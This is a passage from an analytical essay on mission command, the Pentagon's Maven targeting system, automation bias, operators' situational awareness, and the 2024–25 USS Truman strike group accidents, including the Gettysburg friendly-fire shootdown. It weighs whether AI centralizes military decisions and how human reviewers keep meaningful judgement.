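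Armed forces already have a doctrine about who decides, called mission command. Commanders state their intent, and subordinates decide how to carry it out.

### From Jena to the Army's manual

After Napoleon defeated the Prussian army at Jena in 1806, its reformers realized that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of that staff in 1857, wanted orders to give the main objective and little else. He thought a commander who keeps intervening does other people's work, makes them less effective, and takes on more tasks than he can finish. The German army wrote his ideas into its regulations in 1888.

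The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) starts from a similar premise, that no one person can know enough to make every important decision in combat. It lists seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. A mission order states the result the commander wants but not how to achieve it. Suppose a company has orders to take a bridge by dawn so that the brigade can cross the river. If the enemy has destroyed the bridge, a company commander who knows the purpose can secure a ford upstream without waiting for new orders.

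The Army recommends giving subordinates more freedom in some operations than in others. An air assault or a river crossing requires many units to coordinate closely, so commanders control it more tightly than a pursuit. They are also supposed to consider the risk, any legal ambiguity, and how well they have trained their subordinates. An article in War on the Rocks quotes Andrew Hill and Heath Niemi, who call mission command "just one of many possible answers to the question of control". The article's example is General Douglas MacArthur in Korea, whose independence led first to the destruction of the invading North Korean army and then to a long retreat from the Chinese.

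Mission command is also narrower than the Berkeley group's deference to expertise. It passes authority down to subordinate commanders, and only as far as their superior trusts them, whereas a deck hand can halt a landing under a standing rule whether or not his captain trusts him.

### What officers say happens in practice

General Stephen Townsend, who then ran the Army's training and doctrine, said that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere", according to the Department of War. Inside Defense reported that he said an "alarming number" of people in uniform doubted the Army practised it consistently.

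Doug Orsi and Bobby Mundell, two retired colonels, looked for reasons in a 2019 article for War Room, the Army War College's online journal. They analysed 52 student research projects on mission command, in which students blamed bureaucracy at home bases. In focus groups, battalion and brigade commanders and senior sergeants said they doubted the expertise of captains, majors and mid-level sergeants. Orsi and Mundell think the deeper cause is the risk to a superior's career. When something goes wrong, they write, the Army's instinct is to create a checklist and require approval from higher up. The manual gives commanders another reason to keep control, since they can delegate authority but not responsibility.

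This evidence comes from people who chose to write about micromanagement or answer questions on it, so it does not show how common the problem is. But Orsi and Mundell say that soldiers get much more freedom in the field than at home, partly because commanders struggle to micromanage units spread over kilometres. If so, mission command has depended on distance as well as trust, which matters for AI because better sensors and networks make distant units easier to micromanage.

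### How the Maven Smart System works

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in surveillance footage automatically, so that analysts would not have to watch it for hours. The software company Palantir later built the Maven Smart System, which now covers most of the process of finding and striking a target. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes a demonstration that March by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. The process runs roughly as follows:

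1. Maven combines feeds from many sensors and intelligence sources on one map. Decision-makers had previously consulted eight or nine separate systems.
2. Algorithms pick out objects that may be targets and put them in order of priority. A user can turn an object on the map into a formal detection with three clicks.
3. The detection enters a workflow, where officials decide whether to pursue it.
4. The software proposes courses of action, including which aircraft or weapon to use, and officials choose one.
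5. They act on the target from the same system, which also helps them assess the strike afterwards.

On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a programme of record, with its own line in the defence budget, by the end of September. The contract's ceiling had already risen from $480 million in May 2024 to nearly $1.3 billion a year later. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist who wrote a book on the project, said in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* that the system had more than 25,000 accounts, with users in every combatant command.

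Maven's maker, Palantir, has made the largest claims for its productivity. Shyam Sankar, the company's chief technology officer, said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months, whereas in the 2026 war with Iran one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. That would make each planner about 1,300 to 2,600 times as productive. The figure is hard to believe unless it leaves out most of the people who collected the intelligence and reviewed the targets. General Michael Kurilla, who led US Central Command until 2025, said more data had created a need for more people to review and approve targets, according to Lyngaas in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*.

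### The argument that AI centralizes

Senior commanders can now watch a distant unit in almost real time. Air University's *Mission Command*, an annotated reading list, describes research in which strategic commanders following data feeds felt compelled to intervene when a tactical commander departed slightly from what they expected. Over time, this oversight reduced trust, and subordinates became less used to deciding for themselves. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, favour AI in command but also warn that more visibility can tempt leaders to "hover over every tactical decision".

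Some decisions do belong higher up. The Army scientist Alexander Kott told Breaking Defense that long-range missiles and cyber attacks can converge on one target from thousands of miles apart, and that someone at a higher level has to coordinate them. The analyst Sidharth Kaushal saw a coherent case for an "all-empowered theater commander", who could be very effective "when everything goes right".

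Headquarters can also centralize a decision without intervening, because whoever chooses what the algorithms look for and how they rank the results influences what every user sees first. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) reports that Feinberg wants AI at the centre of the plan to connect all the military's sensors and weapons, and that he moved Maven's administration into one Pentagon office. A former senior defence official said it would be "a big deal" if Maven became a platform that commanders use to direct forces, rather than one that gives people a picture of the situation.

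However, one commander cannot personally decide everything such a system brings in. Kurilla said Central Command could strike over 1,000 targets every 24 hours. A general who approved each one, without sleeping, would have 86 seconds per target. If a proper review takes 15 minutes, 1,000 reviews take 250 hours, or a day's work for about 21 people on twelve-hour shifts. Commanders can approve some targets in advance or in groups, but they have to delegate the rest, as Moltke would have predicted. At a headquarters, they will probably delegate to staff officers in the same building, who are no closer to the target than the general is.

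### The argument that AI pushes decisions down

*AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures* (2025) argues that headquarters, which have grown to handle more information, are now so large that they endanger mission command, and that AI agents could take over routine staff work. Small units could then have analysis that now requires a large staff. In *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (2025), Jensen and Kwon imagine an infantry company in 2028 whose commander uses drones, satellites and terrain models to choose the ground that protects the flank. Algorithms suggest where to engage the enemy, and platoon leaders refine the suggestions.

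An enemy may also force small units to decide for themselves. Townsend and two colleagues warned that opponents of similar strength can jam American command systems, according to a summary by UNAM (2019), Mexico's national university. A large headquarters is also an easy target, and the Army is adapting its command posts, as Stenson (2026) explains in *ADN 1-26 Evolving the Command Post to Employ C2 Nodes*. A junior officer who has lost contact with headquarters has to rely on the commander's intent.

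A drone that has lost contact can only act on what people gave it before launch. Jensen and Kwon suggest that a soldier could state the commander's intent to a swarm of drones if the algorithm shares enough context with the soldier. That condition is demanding. A lieutenant can ask what an order means, and her captain knows from training with her how she is likely to read it. With a drone, the important decisions may rest with whoever set its rules, perhaps months earlier, rather than with the soldier who launched it.

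Matei and Reed want detailed data to flow up from the field and short, selected guidance to flow down. They describe a Ukrainian captain who sees one alert about an armoured column, without the full feeds, and requests a strike. Software has already filtered what he sees, so if it wrongly discarded a report that would have made him hesitate, he cannot know that the report is missing. Matei and Reed suggest ways to think about the right balance of information, but they don't test whether units that use these ideas make better decisions.

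### Prediction and judgement

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Goldfarb and Lindsay explain why neither argument is complete. They argue that by making prediction easier, machine learning makes good data and clear judgement more valuable. Georgia Tech's account of their work divides a decision into four parts: data, prediction, judgement about how to act in line with one's goals and values, and action.

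Suppose an algorithm gives a probability p that a vehicle is a missile launcher rather than a civilian truck. Let V be the value of destroying a launcher and C the harm of destroying a truck. Striking is worthwhile on balance only if p × V is greater than (1 − p) × C, so p must exceed C / (C + V). That threshold is 80% if C is four times V and 90% if C is nine times V. The algorithm can estimate p, but people have to decide how bad it would be to hit a truck.

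Suppose headquarters sets the threshold at 80% and the algorithm returns 85%, so the workflow recommends a strike. A captain nearby may know that it is market day, when farmers park long trucks along that road. She would lower p and, because people are standing around the trucks, raise C. Her knowledge affects the decision only if she can change those numbers or stop the strike.

Any of the four parts can sit high or low in the organization:

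| Part of the decision | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|
| Data | feeds go to headquarters, which selects what to pass on | units see the feeds and can add what they know |
| Prediction | everyone uses one model that local users cannot correct | units can report and correct its mistakes |
| Judgement | headquarters fixes the thresholds | local commanders set them within the commander's intent |
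| Action | headquarters assigns the weapon | the unit uses its own |

An armed force can decentralize action while centralizing everything else, in which case its soldiers would fire their own weapons more often but make fewer decisions.

In the war in Ukraine, different armies handled prediction and judgement. Manson describes how American analysts passed "points of interest" to the Ukrainians, leaving them to choose what to attack so that the United States would not become a direct participant in the war. In one case the Ukrainians hit a mobile missile launcher 18 minutes after receiving its location. This suggests that separating prediction from judgement need not be slow, though an error rate can't be inferred from one success.

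### Two exercises at the Army War College

There is little public evidence on how AI changes who decides in a headquarters. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two exercises at the War College in July 2025. In a wargame for staff officers, one team asked an AI system based on OpenAI's GPT-4o for a plan. The plan looked sound but ignored resource limits. The players discovered this 30 minutes into the game, yet one still said, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

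In the other exercise, Army strategists in training wrote policy proposals for responding to a Chinese cyber attack. Neither the students nor the AI mentioned Taiwan. The lead facilitator noticed the omission because he had seen earlier classes discuss Taiwan when it was more often in the news. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot reason about situations without precedent. The exercise only weakly supports that conclusion, since the students missed Taiwan too. It better supports deference to expertise, because the facilitator had experience that was not in the scenario or the students' papers.

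Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and newer models would probably plan better than GPT-4o. But the players in the wargame already knew the plan was wrong. The problem was that authority had moved to the system that produced it, and a system that is right more often may make this worse.

### Whether AI resolves Perrow's dilemma

Perrow thought that complex, tightly coupled systems need both central control and local discretion. AI would resolve his dilemma if it showed headquarters the local conditions and each unit the overall situation. Shared maps like Maven's do some of this, and an officer who can see neighbouring units needs fewer orders to stay out of their way.

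But AI also adds to both sources of danger, complexity and tight coupling. Mind Matters' *Study* (2022) reproduces Goldfarb and Lindsay's prediction that armed forces will become more complex as they adopt AI, because they have to manage data and judgement across many kinds of decision. Faster targeting tightens the coupling because it leaves less time to catch an error before a strike. Replacing eight or nine systems with one can remove independent checks. In 1980, officers recognized the false missile warnings by comparing the computers' output with the sensors. Maven's users can show or hide types of data on their map, but this helps only if they have time and can still reach the original source.

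Human staffs also lose local knowledge. A patrol's report gets shorter at each level, and the general may read one line of it. But he can telephone the patrol, as the officer at Volk Field telephoned Duluth in 1962. With AI the loss can happen earlier, when engineers decide what the software should recognize. Manson reports that early in Project Maven, Microsoft found finer categories too hard to distinguish, so its algorithm labeled objects only as people or vehicles. Experienced drone analysts could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a grocery basket. The algorithm's labels left out such differences, and no one higher up could recover them by querying it. The algorithms have since improved, but every such system has categories, and local knowledge that fits none of them is lost.

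AI mostly moves the loss of local knowledge from the chain of reports to the design of the system and the data it receives. Whether that is an improvement depends on the task. The gain in coverage probably outweighs the loss for locating missile launchers across a whole theatre. But recent local knowledge may be all that matters in deciding whether a database is still right about how a particular building is used, as in the strike on a school at Minab, Iran, in February 2026.

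The people who hold that knowledge therefore need a way to stop the process. Brian Hudson argues in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that reviewers do not exercise independent judgement if they see only a final recommendation, cannot inspect the data behind it and have seconds to decide. Giving such reviewers a veto would change little. The Pentagon could give Maven's reviewers the underlying data and the time to question it, but it would then have to accept fewer strikes a day or assign more reviewers. It declined to discuss Maven's use with DefenseScoop, citing operational security.

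## Whether operators keep their own picture of events

A reviewer with the data and enough time can still approve a bad recommendation if she lacks her own picture of events to compare it with. That picture depends on tacit situational awareness, an operator's practised sense of what is happening, which nobody can fully write down or display.

### Having the bubble

Sailors in a warship's combat centre say that someone "has the bubble" when she knows where the nearby ships and aircraft are, what her own ship's sensors and weapons are doing, and roughly what should happen next. *Research in nearly failure-free, high-reliability organizations* (Roberts and Rousseau, 1989) uses the phrase as its subtitle. She fits each new report into this picture and notices when one doesn't fit. She can lose the bubble even when all the equipment is working, which is one reason to have several people "just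 watching" in a carrier's Combat Direction Center.

Much of this knowledge is hard to put into a computer. In the 1980s the Navy tried to introduce a system called ZOG on USS Carl Vinson. To make it work as intended, someone would have had to enter almost everything there was to know about how the ship operated. Rochlin and colleagues thought this nearly impossible without a special effort to collect the information.

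The sense of having the bubble also takes a long time to develop. Rochlin and colleagues borrowed a five-step scale of skill from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart. Most officers get no further than the fourth step, proficiency, at which they recognize a situation and act without working through each stage. Chiefs who have practised a small range of skills for many years reach the fifth, expertise, and can rely on intuition. An armed force that wants people with the bubble therefore has to give them years of practice, and computers change what they practise.

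### What the grease pencil did

On 1980s aircraft carriers, operators read sophisticated radars and logged the data by hand with grease pencils. Suppose a plotter marks an approaching aircraft on a transparent board once a minute and writes its altitude beside each mark. At 450 knots the aircraft covers 7.5 nautical miles a minute, so the marks might be at 60, 52.5 and 45 miles, with altitudes of 8,000, 9,500 and 11,000 feet. The plotter knows the aircraft is climbing because he has just written three rising numbers, and anyone who looks at the board can see this too. The display on USS Vincennes showed only the current altitude.

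The plotter also marks aircraft that turn out to be harmless, so he learns what ordinary traffic looks like. Gene Rochlin's book *Trapped in the Net* (1997) argues that computerized systems remove this slow manual work, and with it the experience operators use to build their picture. In normal conditions the crew performs as well as before or better, so their superiors have no reason to think anything is missing. They find out when the crew has to take over because the computer has failed or a situation has arisen that its designers did not expect.

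By then the crew may also have more to do. In *Little crashes lead to big crashes*, an article about Rochlin's book, Leonard (1997) explains that computer networks leave less and less slack for error even as people depend on them more. Rochlin's example was an angry message he found at noon from someone who had written to him at nine and expected an answer by then. People soon come to regard a faster system's pace as normal. A combat centre that can follow twice as many aircraft will probably be given twice as many, and its crew could not follow them all by hand even if they remembered how.

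Operators had raised the problem earlier. Rochlin (1989) reports in a draft paper, *The case for experiential knowledge*, that people in the organizations the Berkeley group studied were afraid new technology would take away their spare capacity, their chance to learn from small errors, and the experience they needed to act on instinct when automation failed. Errors would become rarer but more serious, and managers would respond by buying more automation. Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist who studied industrial process control, had already pointed out the irony that designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much as they can, then rely on those same operators to take over in abnormal conditions.

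### Which skills fade

Rochlin did not really prove that the loss occurs. Ladkin (1997), a computer scientist who reviewed the book, points out that Rochlin compares accidents in which pilots saved a crippled aircraft by superb handling with accidents in which crews of automated aircraft misunderstood what the automation was doing or clung to a mistaken diagnosis. Nobody had shown that the second group made their mistakes because they lacked the hands-on skill of the first.

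Ladkin also objects that Rochlin never defines the "distance" that computers are supposed to put between people and their work. On some Airbus aircraft, in certain modes, the thrust lever sets a speed and the computer adjusts the engines to hold it. The pilot no longer controls thrust directly, but he usually wants to control speed, so he may be closer to his task than before.

Later studies partly answer the first objection. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues published an experiment in which 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, although they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that the automation normally handled, such as tracking their position without the map display, working out the next navigation step, and recognizing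 that an instrument had failed. These skills make up the bubble. The sample was small, but the result suggests that an occasional hour of flying by hand would not preserve them.

The other evidence comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before the centres adopted it and 22.4% of the time a few months afterwards. The study was not a randomized trial, and the doctors' workload and patients may have changed at the same time. Still, the rate fell by about a fifth, and the figures for examinations with AI would not have shown the drop.

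### Patriot crews after 2003

After Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft in 2003, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, worried that crews had trusted the automation uncritically and had not been vigilant. He asked the Army Research Laboratory for help. John Hawley, whose warnings the Army had ignored in the 1990s, worked on the problem there with Anna Mares.

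A Patriot crew in automatic mode may have almost nothing to do for days, then seconds to decide whether the computer is wrong. People are bad at this kind of watching. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth asked observers to watch a hand moving around a clock face for occasional double jumps, and they missed noticeably more jumps after the first half-hour. Ordering crews to be vigilant will therefore not do much good. Hawley and Mares recommended that the Army redesign the job so that people actually supervised engagements, and that it train crews to a much higher standard.

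The Army's own inquiry found that training emphasized rote drills over judgement. Drills teach a crew to complete an engagement quickly once the computer has identified the target. To recognize a wrong identification, the crew needs to know how the system tends to go wrong and to practice with tracks that are hard to interpret, such as an aircraft whose identification equipment is broken or a false track caused by interference.

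The Army later changed its procedures, made exercises more realistic, and added advanced training for some operators. Hawley doubted that this was enough. Crews need years to develop the expertise he had in mind, and the Army usually moves soldiers to another job before they acquire it. The carrier studies suggest that units can stay reliable despite turnover if long-serving specialists remain. The number of experienced Patriot warrant officers and sergeants may therefore matter more than the length of the course for new crews.

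In 2024 Lauren Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita, of Georgetown University, compared the Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, which can also fire automatically. They preferred the Navy's approach, in which a ship's officers adjust the degree of automation to suit the situation and train to keep control of it. The comparison is plausible but loose. The systems face different traffic, there is no common measure of how well their crews understand what is happening, and Aegis ships have also shot down friendly or civilian aircraft.

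### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, describe it as users "surrendering their judgment to the system". Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated it in 1999 with students who monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit. All the students had accurate gauges, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid partly stopped looking at the gauges. When the aid failed to mention an event, they responded correctly only about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it.

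Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a military version of the problem on 9,000 adults in nine countries, in an experiment published in 2024. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, and could then change their answer after seeing a recommendation from either a human analyst or an AI system that the researchers described in more or less reassuring terms. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Task difficulty and people's confidence in their own ability also mattered.

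This is useful because an officer who has had one short course on AI may be at the most dangerous point on that curve. But the researchers could not randomly assign how much participants knew about AI, so something else about the well-informed ones may explain their caution. The participants were also members of the public, who lost nothing by being wrong. A trained crew member might be more likely to reject a bad recommendation, or more likely to accept it because the system has been right every day for a year.

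Evidence on trained professionals is less reassuring. In a 2025 preprint, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues report a randomized trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training. Doctors whose AI advice contained deliberate errors in half the cases scored 73% on diagnosis, compared with 85% for those whose advice contained none. Few comparable trials have used serving officers. The player in the Army War College's 2025 wargame who defended a bad plan because the machine had approved it showed the same behaviour, but one remark is not enough to show how common it is.

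Whether a crew should have a veto at all depends on two kinds of mistake. Let e be the share of the machine's recommendations that are wrong, c the share of those errors that the crew catches, and f the share of correct recommendations that the crew wrongly rejects. If all errors are equally bad, the veto reduces errors only when

e × c > (1 − e) × f.

Suppose the machine is wrong 5% of the time and the crew wrongly rejects 2% of its correct recommendations.

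| | Errors the crew catches | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|
| No veto | none | 5.0% |
| Crew with the bubble | 80% | 2.9% |
| Crew that has lost it | 20% | 5.9% |

The crew that has lost its own picture of events does worse than the machine alone. As the machine improves, the crew also has to be more accurate to be useful. If the machine is wrong only 1% of the time, even a crew that catches 80% of its errors will add more errors than it removes unless it wrongly rejects fewer than about 0.8% of the correct recommendations. In practice some errors are worse than others, and an armed force may reasonably accept several missed targets to avoid shooting down one airliner. But the calculation shows that having a human in the loop is not a safeguard in itself.

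### In defence of the displays

Navies had good reasons to replace plotting boards. The US Navy began to install computerized plots in the early 1960s because plotters could not keep up with jets. A plotter who takes five seconds to mark an aircraft can update 12 a minute. With 24 aircraft, each mark is up to two minutes old, and a jet flying at 450 knots may be 15 nautical miles from where the board shows it. Plotters also mishear numbers and make arithmetic mistakes, which a good display can prevent.

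Crews can also lose their picture of events when they have very little technology. In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, a Boeing 747 that had strayed hundreds of kilometres off course. Ladkin compares it with the Vincennes shootdown five years later. In both cases the airliner was somewhere unexpected, the people involved thought it was behaving like a military aircraft, and they were in too much of a hurry to check properly. The Soviet controllers had only radar and radio. The Vincennes's computers supplied much more evidence that the aircraft was harmless, but the crew misread it. Ladkin concludes that the technology mattered relatively little. The comparison shows that this kind of mistake can happen without computers, but two cases cannot show whether computers make it more or less common.

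Operators may also find new ways to build their picture of events. Air traffic controllers used to keep a paper strip for each flight, which they moved and wrote on as the aircraft progressed, and many thought that handling the strips helped them remember the traffic. In an experiment that Albright and colleagues published in 1995, controllers handled simulated traffic without strips. They performed about as well as they did with strips and did not feel busier, though they called up flight plans on the screen more often and took longer to grant pilots' requests. This is evidence against the strong version of Rochlin's claim, since the controllers evidently kept their picture without handling strips. But they had learned the job with strips, so the experiment does not show whether controllers who never used them would do as well.

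Ladkin writes that programming and monitoring the autopilot is now part of a pilot's job, and that the rules forbid flying some approaches by hand in very bad weather. Horowitz and colleagues write that automation has made airliners and nuclear power plants safer, and that it could give leaders more time to decide in a nuclear crisis.

Some attacks happen too fast for operators to consult their own picture of events. In *Trust in the Machine*, a Naval War College paper, Montgomery (2019) imagines a destroyer in the South China Sea whose officers have set Aegis to wait for human permission. Supersonic missiles hit less than five seconds after the alarm, and the ship is lost. A rough calculation supports her point that the crew would have little time. A radar 15 metres above the sea can first detect a missile flying at 10 metres when it is about 29 kilometres away, and at Mach 3 the missile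 covers that distance in under 30 seconds.

Montgomery's example shows that a crew sometimes should not approve each shot. The captain still has to decide beforehand whether to put the system in automatic mode, and that decision needs someone who knows which airliners are due, what the other side's ships have been doing all day, and whether the radar has been producing false tracks. With faster weapons, the bubble matters earlier in the battle.

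### Testing a crew without its screens

Armed forces have sometimes removed older methods on purpose. Small Wars Journal's *When the Screens Go Dark* describes how the US Army's 4th Infantry Division adopted digital command systems in the 1990s. At least one commander banned paper maps from his operations centre to make his soldiers use the digital ones. This was reasonable, since people who can fall back on paper may never learn the digital system. But a unit that does this cannot know how it would manage if the system failed.

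The Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation in 2006 and resumed about a decade later, partly out of concern that an enemy could interfere with GPS. Officers who once learned the method may still be unable to use it on a ship under attack.

In the 1980s the engineer Mica Endsley developed a direct test of the bubble. The experimenter freezes a simulation at a moment the operators do not expect, blanks the screens, and asks them where the aircraft are, what each one is doing, and what will happen next, then compares their answers with the simulator's record. Rochlin is right about a crew if its scores fall after its ship gets a new AI aid while its results in ordinary exercises improve.

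The crew should also have to continue the battle after the screens go blank, because a crew that knows the situation may still be unable to fight. Evaluators could count how many aircraft the crew still tracks correctly after ten minutes, how many threats it misses, and how many friendly aircraft it engages. These results mean little without a comparison, ideally with similar crews that practise without the system every month and are tested with the same number of aircraft. If the monthly drills make no difference, the time would be better spent on something else.

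A crew will notice a blank screen more easily than a computer that is still running but wrong, so some tests should put a false identification into the simulation without warning. Airport security uses this method, adding images of weapons to X-ray pictures of real luggage to see whether screeners notice them. An armed force would have to keep such tests well away from live systems, as NORAD learned in 1979 when a simulated attack appeared on its warning displays.

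By the rule of three, a crew that passes 10 surprise tests in a row could still fail as many as 30% of the time (the exact bound is 26%). It would have to pass about 60 to bring the bound down to 5%. Few crews will have time for that, but 20 ships could reach that number with three tests each. The result would describe the average ship, so the Navy would still have to look separately at any ship that had just replaced most of its experienced people.

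## Whether peacetime reliability survives combat

Most of the evidence for high reliability comes from work without an enemy. A surprise test can show how a crew handles a false identification, but the crew knows that nobody is trying to sink the ship. The Berkeley researchers themselves expected the balance between safety and effectiveness to shift in wartime.

An enemy chooses when to attack, and will look for the hour when a radar is down or a watch is changing. A failure rate from calm operations is therefore a poor guide to combat, because the rule of three holds only if later trials resemble earlier ones. Combat also leaves less slack. A carrier can usually delay or divert flights, but a jet that is short of fuel cannot wait long, even if missiles are heading for the only deck within reach. Commanders must weigh the risk of an accident against the risk of losing the ship, so they may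 sensibly take chances they would refuse in training. No exercise reproduces months of broken sleep, worn equipment and real fear.

The main test so far is the deployment of the carrier USS Harry S. Truman and its escorts from September 2024 to mid-2025. The strike group lost three F/A-18 jets while fighting the Houthis in the Red Sea, and the carrier collided with a merchant ship. Kirk Lippold, a retired Navy commander, told Task & Purpose that the normal loss is "0 to 1" (*Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, 2025). If carriers lost an average of one jet per deployment, chance alone would produce three or more losses in about 8% of deployments, or about 1.4% if the average were half a jet. People noticed this deployment because it went badly, so bad luck is a somewhat more plausible explanation than these odds suggest.

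### USS Gettysburg shoots down an F/A-18

The cruiser USS Gettysburg commanded the strike group's air defence but had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. The Navy had cut the ships' planned joint practice at sea before the deployment from ten days to two because it was short of refuelling ships on the East Coast, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). An official in the group told investigators that they never had the chance to find out what didn't work and try something else.

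On 21 December 2024, three days after Gettysburg returned to the Red Sea, the group launched its first strikes on Yemen. The times below are in GMT and come from Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Some other details come from The Aviationist and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 17:00 | The strikes launch. Gettysburg had no part in planning them, and many of its watch team do not know when the jets will leave or how they will return. |
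| 18:00 to just after 21:00 | Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, is down. |
| Later that evening | The Houthis respond sooner than expected, with drones and cruise missiles. The group switches some strike jets to defence, which surprises Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges. He calls his superiors to raise concerns. |
| Before 23:25 | The defending jets head back to the carrier. Gettysburg is changing its watch and has reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter can land. The radar on the group's warning aircraft is also faulty. Gettysburg's crew believe every friendly aircraft has landed, and their screens show the remaining jets as "unknown". |
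| 23:25 | Gettysburg fires at the first jet, having taken it for a cruise missile. The two aviators think the shot is meant for a drone until it turns towards them, and then eject. The group's lawyer notices friendly markings on the supposed missile. |
| 23:25 to 23:26 | Gettysburg fires at a second jet. The pilot accelerates, and the missile passes about 100 feet away. The crew also targets a third jet but does not fire. |
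| About 23:30 | Almost five minutes after the first report, the officer on watch for the strike group has still not ordered a ceasefire. |

At some point in those minutes, someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us."

The investigators put most of the blame on Hodges. According to Breaking Defense (2025), they called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and found that he had low situational awareness. His team could not help him regain it. The Navy relieved him of command about a month later.

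His crew also had a faulty identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which requests a coded reply from an aircraft's transponder. It had been failing intermittently and sometimes displayed out-of-date information. Sailors had not properly reported the faults up the chain of command, and those on watch did not know the system was down. Navy officials later told TWZ that related software problems affected other ships. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting defects in Aegis, the combat system that Vincennes also used. This supports Ding's view that some accidents begin in software design, though a crew that knew about the fault could have allowed for it.

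Suppose that 10% of the unidentified objects approaching the carrier that night were missiles. If the IFF system failed to recognize only 1% of friendly aircraft, an object that gave no reply would be a missile with probability

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 92%.

If the system failed to recognize half of them, the probability would be only 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or about 18%. The screen looks the same in both cases, so a crew that does not know its equipment is broken will be far too confident, even if it reasons perfectly from what it sees.

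The Berkeley group has a harder time explaining the lack of challenge to the shootdown. The Navy teaches "forceful backup", which means speaking up, and persisting, when a colleague seems to be making a mistake. Task & Purpose quotes the investigators' finding that people across the strike group had the information and time to prevent the shootdown. The investigators also thought the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot. Gettysburg and its strike group had extra people watching, as the carriers of the 1980s did. But the ships had hardly worked together, and a watcher who does not know the plan cannot easily tell when someone departs from it.

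The investigators were vaguer about fatigue on Gettysburg. They thought "physiological and psychological factors" might have made it harder for the watch to understand what was happening.

When he signed the investigation, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, admitted that he had failed to assess the strike group's total accumulated risk. This resembles the fear Rochlin and colleagues expressed in 1987 about a Navy reluctant to admit that it was not ready. Marine Corps Times reports that details of the shootdown reached social media because aircrew were upset that nobody seemed to be fixing the problem.

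### The carrier's other three accidents

On 12 February 2025 the Truman collided with the merchant ship Besiktas-M near Port Said, Egypt. The Truman was outside the combat zone but going through crowded waters at 19 knots, much faster than planned. The investigators called the collision avoidable and wrote that the captain had "abdicated his responsibility" for navigation to subordinates. They also blamed fatigue and a "just get it done" atmosphere. The captain's late order to turn hard right probably prevented worse damage. Rear Admiral Todd Whalen, who reviewed the investigation, noted that an impact 100 feet farther forward would probably have broken into a compartment where 120 sailors were sleeping.

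The collision, like the grounding of USS Enterprise in the 1980s, was a failure on the bridge, not on the flight deck that the Berkeley group praised.

On 28 April, sailors in the Truman's hangar were moving a jet that blocked a door while the ship dodged a ballistic missile. They had just removed the jet's chocks and chains when the ship turned at 30 knots without an announcement. The jet's brakes failed, and it rolled backwards off the ship, taking a tow tractor with it. The sailor in the jet and the sailor on the tractor both jumped clear. The U.S. Navy first reported one minor injury, but U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) later reported none.

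The investigators named the brake failure as the main cause and poor communication between the bridge, flight deck control and hangar as a contributing one. The hangar's non-slip coating had also worn out. The ship had leaned further in earlier turns without losing a jet. Of the four accidents, this one comes closest to what Perrow called a system accident, because everyone followed standard procedure and several problems, each tolerable alone, combined. Apparently the same missile warning prompted the bridge to turn and the hangar crew to clear the door, and neither knew what the other was doing. The organization learned from the accident and now has a procedure for such turns.

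On 6 May another F/A-18 went into the sea because the gear controlling one of the arresting cables failed as it landed. Both aviators ejected safely. The investigators traced the failure to a missing washer in a damper, a hydraulic shock absorber. According to The Aviationist, the part may have failed days or weeks earlier, while Task & Purpose reports that sailors had reassembled the gear wrongly that morning. Either way, inspections should have caught the problem. Many of the sailors did not understand how the gear worked, the team was short of people, and those who had moved from day to night shifts were tired and cut corners. Seck (2025), in *Is carrier Wi-Fi distracting sailors?*, quotes the investigators' phrase "abject failure". The investigators also suggested that internet access on board had made sailors less committed to learning their jobs, but that is much harder to establish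 than the mechanical cause.

The Berkeley group's best quantitative evidence came from arresting gear, but the group counted only wrong settings. People listening on the voice circuits can catch a wrong setting, but finding a missing washer depends on separate checks by a few mechanics below deck.

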